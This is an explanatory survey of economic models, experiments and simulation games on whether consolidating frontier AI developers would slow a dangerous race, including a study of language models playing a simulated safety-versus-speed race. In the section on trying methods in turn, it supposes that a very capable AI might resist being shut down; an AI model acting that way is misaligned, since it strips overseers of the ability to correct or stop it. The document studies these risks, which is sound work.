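In the public version, a leader that merges with the runner-up only has to stay ahead of the team that was third. With five teams and the same values as before, this merger reduces the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%, even if the merged team is no more capable than the leader was. Merging the two weakest teams does not change the chance of disaster. An American merger would therefore help most if the leader's closest rival were American, and less if it were Chinese.

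Reducing enmity can work as well as reducing the number of teams. Halving *e* among five teams also lowers the chance of disaster to 67%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a clause under which a winner would share extraordinary profits. If such a promise made losing less bad, it could reduce racing without reducing the number of developers.

A more surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, which seems to count against transparency. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that publishing capabilities can reduce competition if teams learn they are far apart, but may lead them to cut corners if they learn they are close. Amodei's estimate that the American companies are a few months apart would put them nearer the second case. However, both models assume that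 teams get this information before making a choice they cannot revise, so they don't describe companies that could see a rival speeding up and respond.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster.

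There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, although their actual motives may differ from those in the model.

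Whether firms should have more resources also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A merger would reduce the number of competitors and give the merged project more resources, but if too many developers stayed outside it, the extra resources could add to the danger.

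Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances, as does adding a public project that puts safety ahead of winning. Europe's plans for its own laboratory would also add a developer, but that laboratory might not put safety first.

### Gan's estimate of the pace of a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of adding another developer. It covers a "takeoff period" between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what fraction of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slowly gives safety research more time to accumulate but also means spending longer with dangerous models. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits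 of all of them.

Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay. For *N* developers, this threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a developer's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The formula multiplies *r* by *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the damage its speed could cause. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals.

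With three developers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, ignoring the harm to rivals adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. Under a rule that sets one pace for everybody, the hurdle is only 0.25%, because nobody can gain on anybody else. Gan's baseline gives these results:

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
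|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When *N* is 1, the formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, so a single developer would slow down just as much as several developers under a binding rule. In this model, the only reason to prefer a merger is that it might be easier to enforce than the rule.

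The chances of catastrophe in the table depend on an assumed starting figure and aren't forecasts. Gan takes that figure, 75% for three developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chooses κ so that three developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then uses the model to calculate what more or fewer developers would do. Gan also tries a starting figure of 25%, which a common rule reduces to 3.8%. If the starting figure is below about 12%, or the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three developers choose the assumed pace.

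Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after each developer has been made to count all the harm its own work could cause closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% when the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the harm is more willing to take risks for the prize.

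As alternatives to merging, making companies liable for more of the harm they cause would address one problem, and sharing the prize would address the other. Publishing every discovery immediately would solve both, because nobody could get ahead and every developer would share the danger of each advance. Gan acknowledges that published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

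Going from three developers to two in Gan's table is more like one developer closing than two merging. Each developer has its own computing power, so removing one also removes its chips. In a merger, the chips and staff would remain.

The result also depends on how danger grows with the number of developers. In the baseline, five developers moving at a given pace are together no more dangerous than two moving at that pace. Gan also tests the assumption that each additional developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The pressure to race then peaks at three developers and declines slightly beyond that, and in Gan's formula it is exactly the same with five developers as with two. Going from five developers to two would still reduce the total danger, because fewer projects could go wrong, but it would give the remaining two no new reason to slow down.

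### One developer's restraint and the White House accord

In Gan's model with three developers, if only one adopts the slow pace that a common rule would set for all three, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.

Developers are more likely to match a rival's small act of restraint when there are few of them. In Gan's model, rivals of similar strength slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer is worth without it, where *N* is the number of developers. Any prize is large enough with two developers, but with five it must be worth more than 15 times as much. UChicago Harris also reports that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to safety, so the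 two models agree most closely when there are two developers.

The White House accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so Gan expects it would not slow the race. Suppose the audits led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. In the model, developers would spend the rest on capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but a common rule on speed with the same safety spending would reduce it to 4%. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so they could reduce the risk further, for example by finding a fault in time.

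A common rule could also conflict with competition law. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish agreements on the pace of research or on safety standards from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case. But the model has no prices or customers, so Gan does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. A merger into one developer would raise more concern about prices than a rule on pace would, because customers would have no other supplier.

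### Why small groups can keep agreements

Developers might keep an agreement without a merger or a regulator if they compete repeatedly, in what economists call a repeated game, and can punish one another for cheating.

Suppose the illustrative contest repeats every month with a new prize of 100 and *k* equal to 1. The developers agree to move very slowly and split each prize equally. A developer that breaks the agreement by moving slightly faster can take nearly all of one month's prize. The others then stop cooperating and race in every later month, which leaves each developer with 100/*n*² a month after costs. Economists call this threat a grim trigger.

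With two developers, a developer that cheats gains 50 in the first month and then loses 25 a month, because it earns 25 instead of 50. The punishment cancels the gain after two months. With five developers, the cheater gains 80 and then loses 16 a month, so cancelling the gain takes five months. With *n* developers, it takes *n* months. For the agreement to hold, each developer must value the next month at least *n*/(*n* + 1) as much as the current one, which is 67% for two developers and 83% for five.

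A developer that breaks the agreement might also reach AGI before the others can respond. If there were a 40% chance of this ending the contest within the month, the next month would be worth at most 60% of the current one, and even two developers could not keep the agreement. Such agreements are therefore most fragile when AGI seems close, which is when a slowdown might be most valuable.

Agreements among fewer developers are also easier to monitor and more likely to hold. Two developers have one relationship to monitor, while five have ten. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two developers and 77% with five.

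*To regulate or not* (2019) makes a similar point with a model in which teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them to move faster. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that ignores them, and that team would win. But in a long race, unsafe behaviour becomes rare if disaster or being caught is likely enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a related model in which a disaster wipes out only the gains of the teams that took risks. This makes caution more attractive than it would be if a reckless team could ruin everyone.

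Having fewer developers does not help much if the remaining ones are too unequal. Suppose the merged Western project has half the outsider's costs. Without an agreement, it would earn about 44 a month and the outsider about 11. An equal split would give the merged project 50, so it would lose only about 6 a month if the agreement collapsed. Those losses would take nine months to cancel the 50 it gained by cheating, longer than with five equal developers. A split of two-thirds to one-third would work better, because the losses would cancel either side's gain from cheating within three months. But China might refuse the smaller share for political reasons.

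### Rivals that can see one another

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two firms will take a dangerous technology if each can stop but cannot start again. Developing it further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop at or before the point where neither would want to go further alone. They also go at least as far as a monopolist, which in this model is a firm whose rival never improves its starting technology.

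A monopolist and competing firms can stop at similar technology levels. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, the monopolist stops at a level of 0.51 and the two competing firms stop at 0.59 or earlier. Merging the firms would then bring rather little benefit, provided that the separate firms can see each other stop.

The argument for an upper limit also works with more than two firms, though the limit can rise as firms are added. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize. Extending that example to *n* equal firms multiplies the extra incentive from competition by (*n* − 1)/*n*, the same factor as in the illustrative contest.

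If news that a firm has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. They may do the same if each thinks the other is probably irrational and will never stop. Faster news usually helps, but when trust is moderate, it can lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

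The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the point where safety and technology are level. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, in which they keep level with safety. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms is not. Between these two thresholds, either can happen. For example, with α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the firms race when the hazard is below 0.5 and may race or pace when it is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, they can pace but cannot both race permanently.

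In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. A government might only need to help them switch together, after which the threat of renewed racing could keep them there. This is a much smaller intervention than a merger. But the firms care only about their own profits, so they would still race if the risk were low for them but unacceptable to everyone else.

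Secret progress makes pacing harder. If firms keep their internal models hidden for a time *L* before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and keep that lead afterwards. Pacing that depends on the threat of renewed racing fails once *L* is too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in evaluators who work inside the companies and report on models before release. Their conclusion conflicts less with Armstrong and colleagues' result than it seems to, because the firms in their model can change course when they learn something.

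*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives much less reason to expect restraint. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure makes firms deploy AGI as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by doing so and could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Its disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes partly from the prize for deploying first. Rivals cannot punish a firm that gains decisive control, but they can catch up or resume racing if it gains only higher profits for a while.

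The 2025 paper finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. It proposes well-designed private liability as a deterrent to unsafe deployment. Liability would leave the number of developers unchanged, but it would work only if a court could make the winner pay.

### What the models leave out

All these models compare outcomes under different fixed numbers of developers. None includes how hard it would be to split up a merged project that turns out badly. They also treat each developer as a single decision-maker, which leaves out races between teams inside a merged project and the possibility that a president orders a project to beat China.

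These models mostly omit ways competitors can improve safety, such as exposing one another's faults or trying different alignment methods. They also leave out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make states fear a sudden shift in the balance of power and act too quickly in a crisis. A merger that slowed companies down but convinced China that the United States was about to dominate could increase that danger.

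The most important thing the models leave out is capture, in which someone seizes the lone developer or uses its AI against the public. They assume only that the developer slows down to protect its own future. Simple arithmetic with Gan's figures shows how much this omission could matter. In the case with a 25% chance of catastrophe, replacing three developers with one reduces that chance to 3.8%. If permanent capture would be as bad as the catastrophe and could happen only after a merger, the whole benefit would be cancelled by a 22% chance of capture in the event that the merged project avoided catastrophe. In the case that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the chance of capture would have to be 73% to cancel the benefit.

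This comparison overstates the case for merging because it assumes that separate developers would keep racing. If governments could enforce Gan's common rule on three separate companies, the risk of catastrophe would fall by the same amount, and even a small added chance of capture would make merging the worse choice.

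## Calculating the value of waiting before a merger

A government has to ask how much a merger would reduce racing, whether it could reverse the merger later, and whether it would do better to wait. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how to value waiting before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as clearing a forest.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the forest is worth 40 and the road will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chance. A planner who looks only at averages would build the road, because it is worth 50 on average. A planner who could wait to learn the road's value would build it if it was worth 100 and otherwise keep the forest, which gives an average value of 70. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain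 values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997) restates it with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Option value is the average result of choosing the better course once the facts are known, minus the average result of choosing beforehand the course that looks better on average. For the road, that is 70 − 50 = 20. The planner should wait if going without the road for a period would lose less than 20. Option value is never negative, but it is zero if the planner learns nothing useful while waiting or can no longer act on what they learn.

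### When waiting is also risky

The forest example is easy because only building is irreversible. A planner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it and build next year. But if a government keeps AI developers separate, one of them might cause a disaster in the meantime or become too powerful to merge.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Companies cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, which is a reason to wait, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act now. In his basic model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts at random, so waiting always brings new information but never removes the uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4% a year and harm that varies by about 20% a year without a trend, the harm must reach twice the level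 that would justify acting under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the pollution were permanent instead of fading by 4% a year, both thresholds would halve.

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) treats the ability to reverse a decision and the ability to postpone it as two separate options. A company that buys a machine it can later resell gets a put option (a right to sell), which makes buying now more attractive. A company that could still buy the machine next year has a call option (a right to buy), which it gives up by buying now. Similarly, a government risks less by merging now if it can undo the merger, and less by waiting if it can still merge later.

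### The merge-or-wait example

Suppose a merger is equally likely to turn out good or bad. A good merger is worth 100, a bad one is worth 0, and keeping developers separate is worth 60. If the government merges them now and the merger is bad, it has a probability *u* of undoing the merger and getting back to 60. Merging now is therefore worth 50 + 30*u* on average.

If the government waits, it learns whether a merger would be good or bad. It leaves the developers separate if the merger would be bad, and if it would be good, it can still merge them with probability *m*. Waiting would be worth 60 + 20*m* if it were safe, but a disaster worth 0 could happen in the meantime with probability *r*, so waiting is worth (1 − *r*)(60 + 20*m*).

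The 20 is the option value from Fisher's formula, and the government gets the full 20 only if it is certain it can merge later. The 30 is the most that the ability to undo a merger can be worth. The table gives the highest risk of disaster at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Chance of undoing a bad merger (*u*) | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 20% | 26% |
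| 0.5 | Merge now | 7% | 14% |
| 0.8 | Merge now | Merge now | 3% |

"Merge now" means that merging is better even if waiting is perfectly safe. If *m* is 0.8, two advisers who agree that waiting carries a 10% risk of disaster could still give opposite advice if one thinks a bad merger has a 20% chance of being undone and the other thinks 80%. If separate developers added 3% a year to the risk of disaster, the first adviser could support waiting for about ten years and the second for about ten months. Much of the dispute about merging may therefore be about *u*, even when people argue mainly about how dangerous AI is.

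The result also depends on how bad a bad merger would be. If it would only be slow and wasteful, worth 40 instead of 0, the 26% in the table falls to 5%. If it would be a permanent dictatorship that people thought worse than the disaster, worth −50, the 26% rises to 53%.

Abel and colleagues find that more uncertainty raises the value of both the option to act later and the option to undo an action, so its overall effect on the case for waiting is ambiguous. If a good merger were worth 120 and a bad one −20, the average would still be 50, but the value of waiting would rise by 10*m* (before allowing for disaster) and the value of merging now would rise by 10*u*. The extra uncertainty would favour waiting only if a later merger were sufficiently more likely to be possible than undoing a bad one.

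### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the government learns for certain whether a merger would be good without having to try one, but it might learn much less. If waiting had only a 50% chance of giving an answer, and the developers stayed separate when it gave none, the 26% would fall to 18%. The government might learn more from a pilot project like Belfield's.

The example also leaves out disasters that the merged project might cause. If merging now carried a 10% risk of disaster, the 26% would rise to 34%. The relevant risk is the extra danger from keeping developers separate, which is usually less than the total danger from AI.

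A single figure for *u* can also mislead. Abel and colleagues point out that a steel company wants to sell its plant when demand for steel is low, but that is when buyers will pay little for it. Similarly, a government would most want to break up a merged project that a small group had captured, but that group would be the hardest to remove. Breaking up an ineffective bureaucracy might be fairly easy, so an average across all bad mergers would be too optimistic for the worst ones.

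Nobody has measured any of these inputs for AI. No government has merged the leading developers, so nobody knows how often such mergers turn out well or how often governments can undo bad ones. The record of breaking up other monopolies is the closest evidence on *u*. Estimates of *r* depend on assumptions like the starting figures in Gan's model, and *m* depends on what future governments will be able and willing to do. The values of 100, 60 and 0 are partly moral judgments, so experiments alone couldn't settle them.

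Still, both sides could change some of these numbers. Supporters of an early merger should want a high *u*, so they have a strong reason to write exit clauses and plans for dividing the weights, which most of their designs lack. People who would rather wait should want a high *m*, which a legislature could raise by preparing the legal powers for a later merger.

### Another chance of success, another chance of disaster

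A merger may also reduce the number of independent attempts to make AI safe. If four projects each have an independent 30% chance of finding a safe method, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 76%, compared with 30% for a single project with the same odds.

The same arithmetic counts against separate projects if any of them could cause a disaster. If each of four projects has a 5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note, who thinks attack is easier than defence, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones, so each extra project adds another draw.

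To compare the two effects, suppose each project finds a safe method (30%), causes a disaster (5%) or does neither (65%).

| Projects | At least one safe method | At least one disaster | A safe method and no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 48% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 64% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% | 66% |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 63% |

Six projects are best on these numbers. If each had a 15% chance of causing a disaster, three would be best, and a single project would be best only if that chance were 35% or more. These results favour several projects, but they assume that each project's odds stay the same however many there are. If racing among four projects cut each one's chance of finding a safe method to 10% and raised its chance of disaster to 15%, the chance of a safe method and no disaster would be 21%, lower than the 30% for a single unhurried project.

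The calculation also assumes that whichever company finds a safe method shares it. If the other companies never adopt the method, its discovery does little to make their models safe. Sharing the method early may also prevent some of the disasters in the table.

### When projects use the same methods

*Correlated failure* is the failure of several projects at once because they share a method, supplier or assumption. If four companies all use one method that works either for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30%, the same as for a single project. If their attempts are independent, the chance is 76%. If these two cases are equally likely, the chance is 53%.

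Competition can make this problem worse. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model two rivals who each choose a research project, where more unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner gets the whole reward. When one rival chooses a more unusual project, it becomes more likely that one of them will succeed where the other fails. Society gains whichever rival succeeds, but the rival who paid for the unusual project gets nothing if the other wins. The rivals therefore choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin get the same result in a version where each project either succeeds or fails and the winner does not take everything.

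They also find that rivals often take too much risk. Suppose one firm's result will fall between 4 and 5. If its rival chooses a project with the same range, a result of 5 is sure to win. If the rival chooses a riskier project, with results between 3 and 6, the average is the same but a result of 5 may lose. The rival has no reason to take the other firm's loss into account. The model does not include disasters, so it may understate the harm from this kind of risk-taking in AI.

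Shared methods also make a disaster at one or more of the four projects less likely, if the disasters would all come from the same flaw. But companies could share a safety method and still have separate accidents, for instance because one was careless with its tests. Four projects would then have the same 30% chance of finding a safe method as one project, but a 19% chance of disaster instead of 5%, so merging would clearly be better.

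The director of a merged project could improve on the market by giving each team a different approach, but might favour one approach instead. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that one organisation's parallel trials may be correlated because it prefers certain broad technical approaches. The number of independent attempts therefore depends on how a merged project is run as well as on how many companies there were before.

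### Trying methods in parallel or in turn

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, based on research for the US Air Force, Richard Nelson (1959) found that the case for paying for parallel attempts is strongest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer recounts an example from Nelson's 1961 article. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the whole project costs an average of $90 million and takes an average of 58 months. Building two and choosing the better one reduces the averages to $88 million and about 51 months, so the apparent duplication saves both money and time.

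Scherer objects that Nelson didn't consider trying designs one after another. If the Air Force built as many as three prototypes, one at a time, and stopped at the first good one, the average cost would fall to $80.4 million, but the average time would rise to about 66 months. A merged AI project with no close rival could take the extra time. Companies in a race would find that harder, because a rival might finish while they were still on their second attempt.

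Trying methods in turn works only if people survive the failures. The Air Force could scrap a bad prototype, but a very capable AI might resist being shut down. Nelson's advice to run parallel projects in the early, cheap stages fits this problem fairly well. Many separate teams could test safety methods on smaller models, where failure would do little harm, and fewer projects could do the most dangerous training. This would keep most of the independent attempts with fewer chances of disaster, if methods that work on small models also work on the most capable ones.

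## Experiments and simulation games

The models and calculations so far rest on assumptions about how developers would behave. Economists have tested one of these assumptions, that small groups hold back more easily than large ones, by paying people to run imaginary companies. In two studies published in 2026, researchers put people, and then AI models, into simplified AI races.

### Markets with two to five firms

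Most of the evidence on group size comes from Cournot markets, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn the most in total if they all kept output low, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. In a typical experiment, participants choose their firm's output many times with the same partners, usually without talking, and their pay depends on their firm's profit.

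*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments of this kind and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms. The table compares the results with the theory. Its figures are for the market used in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021), where the price is 81 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make.

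| Firms | Total output that earns the group most | Total output if each firm maximises its own profit | What Huck and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 53 | Some collusion |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | Output near the self-interested level |
| 4 | 40 | 64 | Output at or above that level |
| 5 | 40 | 67 | Output at or above that level |

When firms each act in their own interest, their total output rises with the number of firms, so experimenters measure cooperation by how far a group's output falls below that self-interested level. Huck and colleagues never found collusion in markets with four or five firms, and some of these groups produced more than the self-interested level. Each firm earns less when a market has more firms, so the experimenters adjusted the rate at which they converted participants' points into money.

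Later experiments mostly had similar results. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 people and found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

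In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied markets where firms set prices instead of output. They found that communication raised profits for any number of firms, with medium-sized groups gaining the most. This gives some support to having four or five AI companies negotiate rather than merge, because experiments without communication may underestimate what such a group could agree on.

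### Collusion as a stand-in for a slowdown

Engel (2015) explains in *Tacit Collusion* that competition authorities may block a merger if it makes the remaining firms more likely to hold back together. Supporters of merging AI developers hope for much the same effect. In both cases, every member gains if all hold back, but each is tempted to leave it to the others.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because cheating in these experiments earns only a slightly higher payment for one round, and participants usually see their rivals' output in time to respond. A developer might be able to cheat in secret and reach AGI first, so a slowdown would probably be harder to maintain than a price agreement among the same number of firms.

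On the other hand, colluding firms harm their customers and may have to hide from the law. A slowdown could have public and government support, and inspectors could help enforce it. Executives who feared for their own lives would also have a reason to hold back, one that participants in laboratory markets don't have.

### Fewer players or better incentives

Reducing the number of firms in a Cournot market also changes how much each firm can gain by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas tried to separate the effect of this change from the effect of the number of firms in an experiment where 360 people played 20 rounds with fixed partners. In the standard version, a firm in a pair gained 32 points from full cooperation, compared with self-interested play, and could gain another 36 by cheating. In a group of four, a firm gained 144 points from full cooperation and could gain another 225 by cheating,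 so the temptation to cheat was greater relative to the benefit of cooperating.

With these standard incentives, pairs produced 2% more than the self-interested level and groups of four produced 30% more. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that the gain from cooperating was the same in groups of two, three and four, and so was the gain from cheating. The difference in average output disappeared, and all three group sizes produced within about 2% of the self-interested level. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that regulators should pay more attention to incentives than to the number of firms.

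Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the main payoffs constant but reached a different result, with cooperation falling as groups grew. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6, whatever the size of the group.

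Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, since a player in a large group may be willing to cooperate but doubt that everyone else is. Their result is probably more relevant to AI than that of Hanaki and Masiliūnas, who used a fixed number of rounds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's games could end at any moment, so players always had a possible future to protect, and AI developers also do not know when their race will end. However, the group-size effect was weaker when the payoffs made cooperation harder, so a merger might add less restraint in the situations where restraint is already most difficult.

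In another version, participants could choose any level of cooperation between the two extremes. Cooperation fell sharply, even though cautious players could now start with a small concession. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that the intermediate choices led to escalating conflict. If developers behaved similarly, they might keep an agreement to stop more easily than the agreement to go somewhat slower that Amodei proposes.

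### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment closer to the subject. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more.

Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both played safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the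 end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

The winner then risked a setback that would make them lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

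The scoring explains why people took risks in this game. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always played safe would each earn 59 points. If one of them played unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, one unsafe round carried only a 10% risk, so the player could expect about 99 points. But if both always played unsafe, each could expect only about 7.

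From the second round on, participants played unsafe about 56% of the time under both the 60% and the 90% maximum, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play under the 90% one. The rate was 64% with the 10% maximum, but the experimenters added that group later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. Once the analysis adjusted for such differences, the effect of the maximum was no longer statistically significant. A separate test of participants' appetite for gambling also did not predict how they played.

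The experimenters then looked for patterns they had not predicted, which are weaker evidence. The clearest was that players responded to their opponents. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. In the analysis the experimenters had planned in advance, the association was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

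The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to do so again. One reason may be that playing unsafe is how people get ahead.

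The race always had two players, so the experiment could not show whether fewer developers would be safer. People still played unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that reducing the number of developers to two would not by itself make development safe. If the evidence on falling behind holds up, the leaders of a merged Western project might feel able to slow down, while a Chinese developer that had fallen further behind might take more risks to catch up.

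### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same game. The models chose at the same time, without knowing when the race would end.

In two-player races, the models behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People played unsafe 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but individual people varied much more than copies of the same model did.

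Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often they played unsafe, averaged over the three levels of risk. The two-player figures come from separate races.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

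The jump from 55% to 84% is weaker evidence for having two developers instead of three than it first appears. Pham and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players. When every company played safe, each earned 1 point a round in a pair, nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. A model might have played unsafe in the larger groups just to avoid losing points. Hanaki and Masiliūnas removed this problem from their market experiment. Each combination of model, risk and group size also had only ten races.

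It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that it was running a company for a very risk-tolerant executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any change in group size did. If companies let AI agents make decisions about development, the agents' instructions might therefore matter more than the number of companies.

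In both the human and AI versions, only the winner can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose therefore expects no setback from playing unsafe, which may partly explain why some players took more risks when they were behind. In a real race, a developer in second place could still cause a disaster that would also hurt its rivals and the public. This shared danger could make developers more willing to hold back together, since each would have a reason to care how safely the others worked. It could also make each of them more careless, as it does in Gan's model. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

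### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games can include diplomacy, spying and sudden crises, which these experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes more capable, and facilitators decide the results of the players' choices. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years.

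They report that races between players were destabilising, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity also came up repeatedly, because a lead is worth much less if a rival can steal the model. Companies' interests also conflicted with those of their governments, which is a reason to doubt that a government could merge its developers without changing how they behave.

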